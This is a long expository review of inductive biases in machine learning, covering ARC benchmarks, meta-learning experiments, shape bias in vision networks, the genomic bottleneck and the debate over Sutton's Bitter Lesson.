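Language models provide stronger evidence. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of random tokens, followed by an unfinished third. The model completed the third correctly 95 per cent of the time. The tokens were random, so it could not rely on familiar word combinations.

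Yang and colleagues then copied the outputs of individual attention heads from a prompt that followed one pattern into a prompt that followed the other. For a fairly small set of heads, this shifted the answer towards the first prompt's pattern. Heads in early layers compared the tokens and passed on the matching token's role in the pattern, largely without its identity, much as the Abstractor does. Later heads predicted the role that came next and looked up the token that filled it.

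An ordinary transformer can therefore learn something like a relational bottleneck and, unlike the ESBN, keep the content available elsewhere in the network. But it does so only after training on a vast amount of text. Llama can work out from two examples which pattern to continue because it learned to recognise patterns during that earlier training. When all the training data are counted, a model with a built-in bottleneck still needs less.

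### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a designer can obtain skill by supplying enough knowledge or practice. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out several terms, the formula is:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)]

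Priors are what a system has before it starts learning, and experience is what it receives while learning. If two programs with the same priors reach the same skill, the one that needed fewer practice problems is more intelligent. By this standard, the ESBN's ability to learn from four training problems is less impressive than it first appears, because its built-in comparison counts as a prior.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to compare people and machines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. The puzzles are meant to assume only priors based on Spelke's core knowledge: objects, goals, numbers and counting, and basic geometry.

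In one puzzle, for example, coloured patches lie on a black background. Every patch of fewer than three touching squares turns green, and larger patches keep their colour. A single blue square and a pair of grey squares would both turn green, but a row of four blue squares would stay blue. The solver has to notice that a patch's size, not its colour, determines whether it turns green.

AI systems did poorly on ARC for several years. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, using a very large amount of computation. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent in February 2026. These scores predate the strongest models of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player must discover.

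High scores don't by themselves establish high intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the benchmark limits the knowledge a puzzle requires but can't limit how much data a model trained on beforehand.

### Two small recursive models

Two models from 2025 did surprisingly well on ARC without training on internet text. One of them, Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules that update at different speeds, an idea its designers took from the different timescales of brain activity. They reported that it scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

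The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 and 2 per cent. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), the foundation then changed one part of the system at a time. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about five percentage points. The outer loop, which repeatedly feeds the model's draft answer back for revision, mattered much more, with even one revision raising the score by about 13 points.

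Much of the model's skill was also specific to the puzzles in the test, and it learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another. It trained on the test puzzles' example pairs and on many rotated, reflected or recoloured copies of them. When the foundation trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31 per cent on the public test set, compared with 41 per cent when it trained on the full training set.

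The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung, supports the foundation's conclusion. It replaces the two modules with one two-layer network of 7 million parameters, which updates its working notes several times, revises its answer and then repeats both steps. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, both higher than the scores the larger model's designers had reported. The useful biases were repeated revision and the symmetries supplied by the altered copies, rather than resemblance to the brain.

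### Graph priors and human answers

ARC can also help researchers study the assumptions people make. *From Priors to Predictions* (Do, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) examines 13,606 attempts by people at 75 ARC puzzles. Different people often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that they shared a mistaken assumption. The paper represents such assumptions as graphs. The nodes specify what counts as a thing (a square, a patch or all squares of one colour), and the edges specify which things can affect each other.

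A graph network with one node for each square and edges between neighbouring squares solved 9 of the 75 puzzles when trained separately on each puzzle, using only its two to six example pairs. All nine solved puzzles had local rules, such as shifting or reflecting a shape.

The puzzle about small patches needed a different graph. Do and colleagues made each patch a node, recorded its colour and size, and removed all the edges. The network then solved the puzzle from four examples. Without the sizes, it never found the right answer, but it sometimes reproduced two common human mistakes: turning only the blue patches green, or turning both blue and grey patches green. It made these mistakes more often when the training and test graphs had different edge densities.

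Another puzzle required completing a pattern by rotating a repeated shape. Do and colleagues searched automatically for graphs that led the network to particular human answers. The network produced the correct rotation when the graph joined every pair of squares. When the graph joined only adjacent squares, the network produced a mirror image, which was a common human error.

These results show that differences in assumptions could produce the answers people gave, but they don't show that people made those assumptions. The search used each human answer to choose the graph, so matching that answer was not an independent prediction. Do and colleagues also acknowledge that several graphs can produce the same answer. In a puzzle about filling an enclosed area, one graph produced both the correct answer and a common mistake. A stronger test would fit a graph to some of a person's answers and use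 it to predict that person's mistakes on other puzzles.

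## Architecture, initial weights and data as sources of human-like bias

Do and colleagues changed a network's answers to ARC puzzles by giving it a different graph. Other experiments change the training data or the initial weights and keep the rest fixed.

### Shape and texture

The preference for shape that helps children learn words persists in adults, who usually name pictured objects by their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) compared people with networks on pictures whose shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, gave this cat a 63.9 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant, and nearly all the rest went to a lemur and a black swan. Across all the pictures, people chose the shape in about 96 per cent of the answers that matched either shape or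 texture, and ResNet-50 did so in about 22 per cent.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A repainted cat keeps its outline, but its texture no longer helps identify it. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time. The architecture was the same, so the texture bias must have depended on the training images.

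Children don't grow up among repainted objects, but networks can also learn to favour shape from milder changes to their training images. Training programs usually crop photographs at random, and a small crop may show a cat's fur without its outline. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that larger crops, combined with blur, noise and colour distortion, made networks classify images by shape rather than texture most of the time. Changing the architecture or the training objective had much smaller effects.

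*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) induces a shape bias by changing the pooling layers so that each takes its maximum over more widely spaced positions. Initial weights also affect shape bias. In 2017, Samuel Ritter and colleagues at DeepMind trained copies of one architecture on the same photographs from different random initial weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, but their bias towards shape over colour varied widely in strength.

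Larger models have come closer to people in how often they choose shape. In 2023, researchers at Google reported 87 per cent shape choices for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on about 4 billion images. That model differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, size and data, so the figure doesn't show which of these differences helped. In 2024, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues tested models that answer questions about pictures, and found they could move the share of shape choices between 49 and 72 per cent by rewording the prompt alone. None of their models reached the human level. These figures are too old to describe the strongest models of late 2026.

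### How an outer loop sets the initial weights

Ritter's networks started from random weights. Meta-learning searches for better ones. The best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), has two nested loops:

1. The program picks a task and makes a copy of the current initial weights, θ.
2. In the inner loop, it trains the copy on a few examples: θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ), where L_train is the error on those examples and α is the size of the step.
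3. It tests the copy on other examples of the same task.
4. In the outer loop, it adjusts θ itself, so that a copy trained in the same way would have done better on that test.
5. It discards the copy and starts again with another task.

Suppose each task is to estimate a number, and the network is a single weight whose value is the estimate. Each inner step moves the weight halfway to the example. The true value is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12. If θ starts at 0 and the first example is 12, the copy ends at 6, which is too low, so the outer loop raises θ. Over many tasks, θ settles at 10, the average.

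Now a new task supplies the example 13. One step from 10 gives 11.5, while one step from 0 would have given 6.5. Bayes' rule would also give 11.5 for someone who expected a value near 10 and trusted that expectation as much as one example. In this sense the outer loop has installed a prior in the initial weight. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes MAML's initial weights as a prior. It also describes a memory-based form of meta-learning, in which the weights stay fixed during the inner loop and a network learns each new task through changes in its internal activity.

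The prior influences the result only if the inner loop takes few steps. A second step on the same example gives 12.25, and ten steps give 12.997, by which point the starting value hardly matters.

### Four architectures before and after meta-learning

Good initial weights can greatly reduce the data a network needs. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) cite a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples after meta-learning, whereas the same architecture with random initial weights needed about 20,000. They asked whether such weights could also make up for an unsuitable architecture. They meta-trained 430 models of four types: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it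 stores and erases. Their method learned the step sizes as well as the initial weights, so its benefits come from both.

One task was to learn a concept, such as "red and small", from labelled examples of 16 objects with four two-valued features. The networks received the objects either as images or as strings of four bits. With five examples and random initial weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 63.5 to 73.4 per cent, depending on the architecture and the format. After meta-learning, accuracy ranged from 82.3 to 85.8 per cent with a single step, so most of the difference between architectures and formats had disappeared.

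A harder task used handwritten characters. The network saw five examples of each of 20 characters and had to classify new examples of the same characters, so guessing would score 5 per cent. The test alphabets were all new. The table gives accuracy after 200 training steps from random weights and after one step from meta-learned weights.

| Architecture | Random weights | Meta-trained on 30 alphabets | Meta-trained on 12 ancient alphabets | Meta-trained on 5 European alphabets |
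|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 | 94.8 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 | 89.6 |

Meta-learning on all 30 alphabets cut the convolutional network's lead over the transformer from 62 percentage points to 5. The meta-trained transformer did better than a convolutional network that started from random weights, although convolution is designed for images. But when meta-learning used only ancient alphabets, the convolutional network led by 34 points. The LSTM performed poorly throughout.

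In the third task, the networks had to infer a remainder function, such as the remainder after division by 7, from noisy examples. After training on odd divisors, they performed fairly well on even ones. Every architecture failed badly on divisors from 21 to 40 after training on divisors from 1 to 20.

Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a network must generalise far beyond the tasks it was trained on. The meta-trained networks had already trained on thousands of other tasks, while the networks with random initial weights were trained only on the new one, so the comparison does not show that meta-trained networks need less data overall.

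### A prior over languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a neural network a prior that a person had written down. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For example, "one or more copies of AB" defines the language containing AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their program builds definitions from a few basic operations, including repetition and synchrony, which makes separate parts of a string match. Definitions with fewer operations are more probable, so the prior favours simple languages.

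They meta-trained an LSTM with 25,000 rounds of MAML on languages drawn from this prior, then tested it on 56 languages from earlier work by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi. Yang and Piantadosi's learner searches explicitly for short rules and uses Bayes' rule to choose among them. The meta-trained LSTM needed about as many examples as this learner, while an LSTM with random initial weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained LSTM took at most five minutes per language, while Yang and Piantadosi's learner took up to seven days.

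McCoy and Griffiths removed one operation at a time from the prior to check that the network had acquired the intended bias. Removing repetition made the network much worse at languages that require it, and removing synchrony made the network worse at languages that require both operations.

The effect on English was small. After training on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, the meta-trained network had a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 for a network that started from random weights. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, given a model's predictions.) The meta-trained network was better with repeated structures, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". It also responded more strongly to a sentence it had just seen, but this advantage remained without synchrony, the operation that McCoy and Griffiths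 had expected to cause it. The gain in perplexity was larger with less data. In the paper's 2023 preprint, meta-training lowered the perplexity of a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text from 57.4 to 51.2. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a published comment, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English.

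### What the outer loop installs

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, questioned whether the network had learned to prefer simple languages. They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 languages, mostly simple ones for some networks and mostly complex ones for others. If the networks had learned a prior from these languages, those trained on complex ones should have generalised worse, but they did equally well.

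Meta-training on a single language also worked if the language needed more than a fixed set of states. One such language is aⁿbⁿcⁿ (abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on), which requires a network to count. Goodale and colleagues changed the symbols in every round so that the network could not memorise them. Practice on this language, or on others of its kind, helped at least as much as practice on the 5,000 languages, while practice on languages that need only a fixed set of states hardly helped. They conclude that the outer loop installs useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simplicity. They did not look inside the networks for a counter, but GRUs, a simpler relative of LSTMs that cannot count to arbitrarily high numbers, gained nothing from the same meta-training, which supports their conclusion.

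*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the network's advantage depends on stopping training early, as in the one-weight example. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues extended this to 55 passes, error on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with many different strings. A Bayesian learner, by contrast, would keep its prior however long it ran.

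They also object that the score considers only the 25 most frequent strings. These are short, and many appear in the training data. On aⁿbⁿ, the network scored perfectly after 1,000 strings with n no higher than 16. When Well and colleagues tested longer strings, it predicted the end correctly only up to n = 38. With 100,000 training strings, the limit was 45. Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the rule, which works for any n. The network did generalise beyond its training data, but not in the way a person who had understood the rule would.

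The basic comparison still holds. The two LSTMs had the same architecture and the same training on each new language, so the tenfold reduction in examples needed came from the initial weights. These weights are a source of inductive bias even if they don't contain the prior that McCoy and Griffiths intended.

### Training for composition

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used memory-based meta-learning to teach a small transformer to combine familiar words in new ways. They first tested 25 people on an invented language. In one version, "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one, "fep" triples the preceding circle, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. "Lug fep kiki dax" therefore means red, blue, blue, blue. The participants studied 14 instructions with their answers, then interpreted 10 new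 ones.

The transformer was trained on 100,000 small languages of this kind, each with its own words and rules. During the test, its weights stayed fixed and its input included the 14 studied examples. The table gives percentages for the most systematic of ten training runs.

| Measure | People | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct answers longer than any studied | 72.5 | 77.8 |
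| Errors that gave each word exactly one symbol | 24.4 | 56.3 |

The transformer's accuracy is close to people's, but the human-like errors were partly in its training data. Lake and Baroni sometimes replaced the correct answers with typical human mistakes, about as often as people made them. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. In a separate task, people had to guess what the words meant without seeing any examples. The transformer reproduced their usual assumptions after training on other participants' guesses.

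On standard benchmarks, the same method almost eliminated some errors without any human data. In one test, the network is given the command "jump" only on its own and must then carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice". The error rate was 99.27 per cent with ordinary training and 0.22 per cent with meta-learning. But the network got every item wrong when the benchmark required longer sequences of actions than those in training, or new sentence structures such as deeper nesting. Lake and Baroni explain that meta-learning works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the items are new. Bencomo and colleagues' networks failed on large divisors for the same reason.

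Meta-learning can reproduce how people learn as well as what they conclude. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a meta-trained network, like people, learned a rule better when examples of the same kind came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Descriptions and programs as training signals

A network trained on structured tasks may not learn the structure. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* compared people with meta-trained agents on puzzles generated from abstract rules and on puzzles that had similar statistics but did not follow the rules. People did better on the rule-based puzzles, while the agents generally did better on the statistically matched ones.

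Sreejan Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to correct this difference. Their agents played a game of uncovering squares on a grid to find a hidden pattern. Some patterns came from people, and others came from a program that imitated the statistics of the human patterns. While learning to play, some agents also had to predict a vector representing a person's description of the pattern, which might mention a line or a corner. Other agents predicted vectors representing short computer programs that drew the patterns using reusable parts the system had discovered.

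Both kinds of extra training made the agents better at the human patterns and worse at the imitations, which matches how people perform. Training with artificial descriptions, or with programs that lacked the reusable parts, did not have the same effect. The game did not change, so the bias came from the added training signal. In the case of language, the bias came from the people who wrote the descriptions, because people leave out whatever they consider unimportant.

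### When architecture matters for language

In 2020, Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained several architectures from random weights on data that fit two rules. For example, the correct output for "aabaa" is "b", which is both the middle symbol and the third. In "aaabaaa", the middle symbol is "b" but the third is "a". LSTMs and transformers tended to choose the middle symbol, which treats the string as nested, while convolutional networks tended to choose the third. LSTMs could also learn to count from a single training example. All the networks had the same data, so architecture affected how they generalised.

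Later work shows that other sources can easily produce or hide such differences. People tend to keep related words close together, preferring "threw out the papers that had piled up since March" to "threw the papers that had piled up since March out". Earlier studies had found this preference in LSTMs but not in some pretrained transformers, but the models also differed in their data and training. In *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) had recurrent networks learn small artificial languages without pretraining and then use them to communicate. The networks at first tended to put short phrases before long ones, which keeps related words close only in languages whose sentences begin with the verb. They consistently kept related words close only when the listening network had to interpret each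 sentence as it arrived, so a recurrent architecture was not enough to produce the human preference.

Architecture can also limit what a network gains from earlier training. McCoy and Griffiths found that their method worked less well for transformers than for LSTMs. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on formal languages before English. Languages with nested dependencies helped most, and a model with a billion parameters then needed about a third less English text to reach the same performance. There was weaker evidence that the formal language should also be within the architecture's computational limits. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the biases of language models come from many sources and act as soft constraints, some specific to language and others useful for many tasks. They argue that innate human biases could have the same form.

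### Evolution and the genomic bottleneck

If a person's lifetime is an inner loop, evolution resembles an outer loop, because natural selection favours animals whose brains start in a state from which they learn well. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that human biases arose this way or that the brain stores them as initial weights. An important difference is that a genome can't set every initial weight separately, as MAML can.

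In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so an arbitrary wiring diagram would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to specify its wiring. The worm's 302 neurons have about 7,000 connections, which would take about 63,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.

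Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as which cell types connect and over what distance. Convolution is a similar rule because it describes a whole layer with one small set of weights. A short rule can specify a great deal of regular wiring, so the limit does not imply that most human abilities are learned. Zador used it to argue that animals depend heavily on innate circuits. The limit also applies to any values that a genome might specify.

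In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They gave each unit a short label and trained a second network, which served as the genome, to compute every connection's weight from the labels of the two units it joined. The second network could be hundreds of times smaller than the first and still produce initial weights that performed well before any further training. On complex problems, these weights also made it easier to learn related tasks. The compression works only for weights with some regularity, so this outer loop selects for simple wiring as well as good performance.

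### What "architectural prior" can mean

An architecture limits which functions a network can represent but does not rank them, so it is not a prior by itself. By "architectural prior", researchers therefore usually mean the architecture together with its standard random initial weights and training method. Changing any of these may change the bias, as happened when ResNet-50 was trained on repainted photographs. Even with fixed weights, a network can show opposite patterns of behaviour, as Russin and colleagues found when they tested language models on familiar and new orderings.

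To attribute a bias to the architecture, an experimenter would have to show that the bias persists after a serious search for better initial weights and data. The convolutional network's lead after training on ancient alphabets is partial evidence of this kind, as is the GRUs' failure to benefit from training on counting. The clearest cases are hard constraints that training cannot remove, such as a graph network's symmetry under renumbering of its nodes.

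## The argument over building knowledge in

The experiments described so far measure the effect of a built-in assumption with today's data and computers. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, in the long run, methods built on researchers' knowledge lose to general methods that can use more computation. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that the essay has become almost a biblical text among language-model researchers. He says they routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit from extra computation without further work.

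### Sutton's premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially.
2. General methods, above all search and learning, turn extra computation into better performance.
3. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way.
4. Researchers should therefore build in only methods that scale with computation.

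Sutton's evidence is historical. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

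Sutton concludes more broadly that, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". That list covers most of what graph networks, slots, equivariant networks and the core-knowledge proposals are meant to supply.

An example with invented figures shows why the lesson would be bitter. Suppose the price of computation halves every 18 months, so a fixed budget buys 4 times as much after three years and about 1,000 times as much after 15. A hand-built program gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and doesn't improve with more computation. A learning program starts at 30 per cent, and each tenfold increase in computation cuts its error rate by a third. After three years, the learning program still gets 23.5 per cent wrong, so the hand-built one looks like the better investment. After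 15 years, the learning program gets 8.9 per cent wrong, which is fewer than the hand-built one.

The learning program overtakes the hand-built one only because the latter stops improving. If built-in knowledge halved the error at every level of computation, as built-in symmetry roughly did for Brehmer and colleagues, a program without it would never catch up.

In May 2026, Sutton condensed the lesson into a 26-word post. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from the same year, Sutton recalls advising researchers not to get distracted by human knowledge and to focus on learning methods that scale with computation. Sutton adds that researchers still need sophisticated algorithms, as long as they scale.

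### When computation is not the bottleneck

Cheaper computation helps only if it can make up for whatever is scarce. Battaglia and colleagues say that trading sample efficiency for flexibility is rational when data and computing are both cheap. By the same reasoning, it is less rational where data are still expensive. A Go program can play a game against itself in seconds, but a chemist who needs a week to make and test a molecule gets 52 results a year, even with faster chips.

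Scientists can also build in exact knowledge. When a molecule rotates, the forces in it always rotate too, whereas the chess advice to avoid doubled pawns has many exceptions. Yet AlphaFold 3 and Kreiman and colleagues' transformer did well without built-in rotational symmetry. Even exact knowledge may therefore not be worth building in if a model can learn it from data easily and accurately enough.

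To deal with scarce feedback, Sutton proposes that an agent learn a model of the world from its own experience and use it to plan, so that it can try out many actions without performing them. He also says that the field has not yet produced systems that do this, so the proposal is still a research programme.

### What AlphaZero started with

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from tens of thousands of human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee (Quanta Magazine, 2018). DeepMind described the new system as starting *tabula rasa*, a blank slate.

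Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this description. Marcus writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied some of all three. They gave it Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves and keeps statistics on how they turn out. They also built in the board, the rules, convolutional layers and a procedure that used the rotations and reflections of the Go board. They left that procedure out of AlphaZero's chess experiments because a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original. Marcus concludes that the programs show the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

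One reply is that AlphaZero had far less built in than its rivals. The New Yorker's *How the Artificial-Intelligence Program AlphaZero Mastered Its Games* reports that David Silver of DeepMind once counted more than fifty hand-designed parts in Stockfish, then the leading chess program, including databases of endgames and special rules for trapped pieces. AlphaZero had two parts, a neural network and tree search. Search is one of the two general methods that Sutton recommends. Marcus and Sutton therefore agree on much of what AlphaZero contained, but differ over whether a search procedure counts as built-in knowledge.

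The rules of a game are a clearer case of knowledge specific to one world. In 2019, DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learned to predict the results of moves instead of using a supplied simulator. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and the same method learned Atari video games. This weakens Marcus's claim that such systems depend on built-in rules. MuZero is also an exception to Sutton's remark about learned models, though only within games. But it kept tree search and convolution, so it doesn't show that a system could do without them.

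Marcus concedes that the case for innate structure is weaker than the case against the blank slate, because nobody had searched systematically for built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of problems.

### Structure and learning together

Battaglia and colleagues object to the third premise, that built-in knowledge eventually becomes an obstacle. They reject the choice between hand-engineering and learning, and point out that biology uses nature and nurture together. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, now argues that none of Marcus's ten primitives needs to be innate. But Marcus quotes him as writing in 1989 that networks generalise better as the amount of built-in knowledge increases.

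Sutton accepts in the essay that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", and says in the 2026 interview that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge. Sutton's premise is that, in practice, time spent encoding knowledge is not spent on general methods, researchers become attached to what they have encoded, and their programs become complicated in ways that make them harder to scale.

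These are claims about how researchers behave, so a few successful hybrids don't refute them. But the history doesn't show that every built-in structure will fail. Sutton himself lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems kept. Vision transformers have since replaced convolution in most of the largest models, but they still apply the same learned functions to every patch of an image. Simple assumptions of this kind have lasted much better than detailed descriptions of what the world contains.

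### Human data as built-in knowledge

Large language models use enormous computation, but they also learn from text that people wrote, so it isn't obvious whether they support the lesson. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The hard reading, which Rogers thinks few language researchers believe, is that scale is all anyone needs. The soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Rogers argues that language models may contradict even the soft reading. Sutton's essay is about the knowledge that researchers put into a program, so it doesn't cover the knowledge in the program's training data.

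Rogers considers Go a poor guide to this question. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs and choose where to learn, and the games are uniform in quality. Text has to be written by people, and its quality depends on their incentives. Model-generated text still depends on people, because the model learned from them. Rogers also describes developers who select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Developers who might have written hundreds of rules in the 1980s now collect hundreds of examples of each rule.

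Sutton partly agrees, calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They allowed enormous scaling, but the internet is finite, and he expects their dependence on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. His deeper criticism, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), is that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. It has no goal in the outside world, so nothing determines whether it has said the right thing. Its weights also stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn when events contradict its predictions.

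Patel, a podcaster, replies that human text provides a useful prior. A model trained on it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then improve on them. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from ten options, and brings a reward only at the end. A system that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, while one that has learned from people to make each choice correctly 80 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 87.

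In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy describes seeing this problem at OpenAI, in an early project to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Rewards were too rare for the agents to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully, but they start from a language model.

Sutton responds that researchers could always start from human knowledge, but that in practice doing so "has always turned out to be bad". AlphaGo Zero's 100 victories over a system that had learned from human games support this. Language models so far don't support it, because reinforcement learning has greatly improved models that began with human text. A system that learns only from experience may still overtake them, but none has done so outside areas such as games.

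### What evolution supplies

Sutton uses animals as an example of learning without human data, telling Patel that squirrels learn about the world and don't go to school. Karpathy replies that animals are not blank slates. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, too soon to have learned how by moving its muscles at random. Karpathy concludes that evolution supplies powerful initial weights, and that much of what looks like learning is maturation. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain networks on internet text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

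Patel objects that a genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain, as Zador's calculation also shows. Evolution must therefore mainly provide a way of learning, while pretraining provides knowledge. Karpathy partly accepts this. Pretraining gives a network both facts and general procedures for solving problems, and Karpathy suspects that the facts sometimes get in the way. Karpathy thinks the aim should be a "cognitive core" that keeps the procedures and drops much of the knowledge.

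George Hotz, founder of the driving-software company comma, takes the comparison further in *where the bitter lesson ends* (2024). He argues that a driving program shouldn't have built-in knowledge of traffic cones, because human DNA contains none. He then asks why engineers should hard-code even what DNA does contain, since evolution is itself a process of search. Marcus rejects the idea that evolution is just slow learning. He argues that if "learning" includes evolution, it includes everything on both sides of the debate, and that evolution's products still have prior knowledge built in.

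Hotz and Marcus can both be right, because Hotz is asking how a prior should come about and Marcus is describing what an individual starts with. Meta-learning, for example, gives a network a strong prior that nobody wrote by hand.

### Three claims about priors

People who cite the bitter lesson often conflate three claims: that learners need no priors, that hand-made priors perform worse in the long run, and that human-like priors are the wrong ones.

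Learners need priors, as the no-free-lunch theorems show, and Sutton doesn't claim otherwise. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* describes Oak, Sutton's proposed architecture. An Oak agent would start with no knowledge of any particular world, but its designers would give it a reward to maximise and a procedure for forming increasingly abstract concepts.

There is good evidence that detailed hand-made priors, such as rules for judging chess positions, do worse than learned alternatives when data are plentiful. There is much weaker evidence that this holds for simple, exact assumptions such as symmetries, or in fields where data remain scarce. Sutton's main examples are also cases in which hand-built knowledge had already done worse, so they can't show how often it remains useful.

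A prior can be human-like without being hand-made, so whether human-like priors are the wrong ones is a separate question from whether to build priors in by hand. A language model acquires many of its expectations about how people behave from people, without any engineer writing them. Engineers can also build in structure that isn't human-like. They built tree search into AlphaZero, and Marcus doubts that people are born with anything like it. Sutton warns against "building in how we think we think", but researchers may be wrong about how they think, so the failure of a program based on their theories doesn't show that people's actual priors would fail.

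In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, former DeepMind researcher Adam Marblestone suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. For example, biases that help with faces and social decisions need not help predict how a protein folds. If so, whether human-like priors are right depends on the task.

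### What recent algorithmic progress consists of

The newest evidence may be less of a problem for Sutton than it first appears. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

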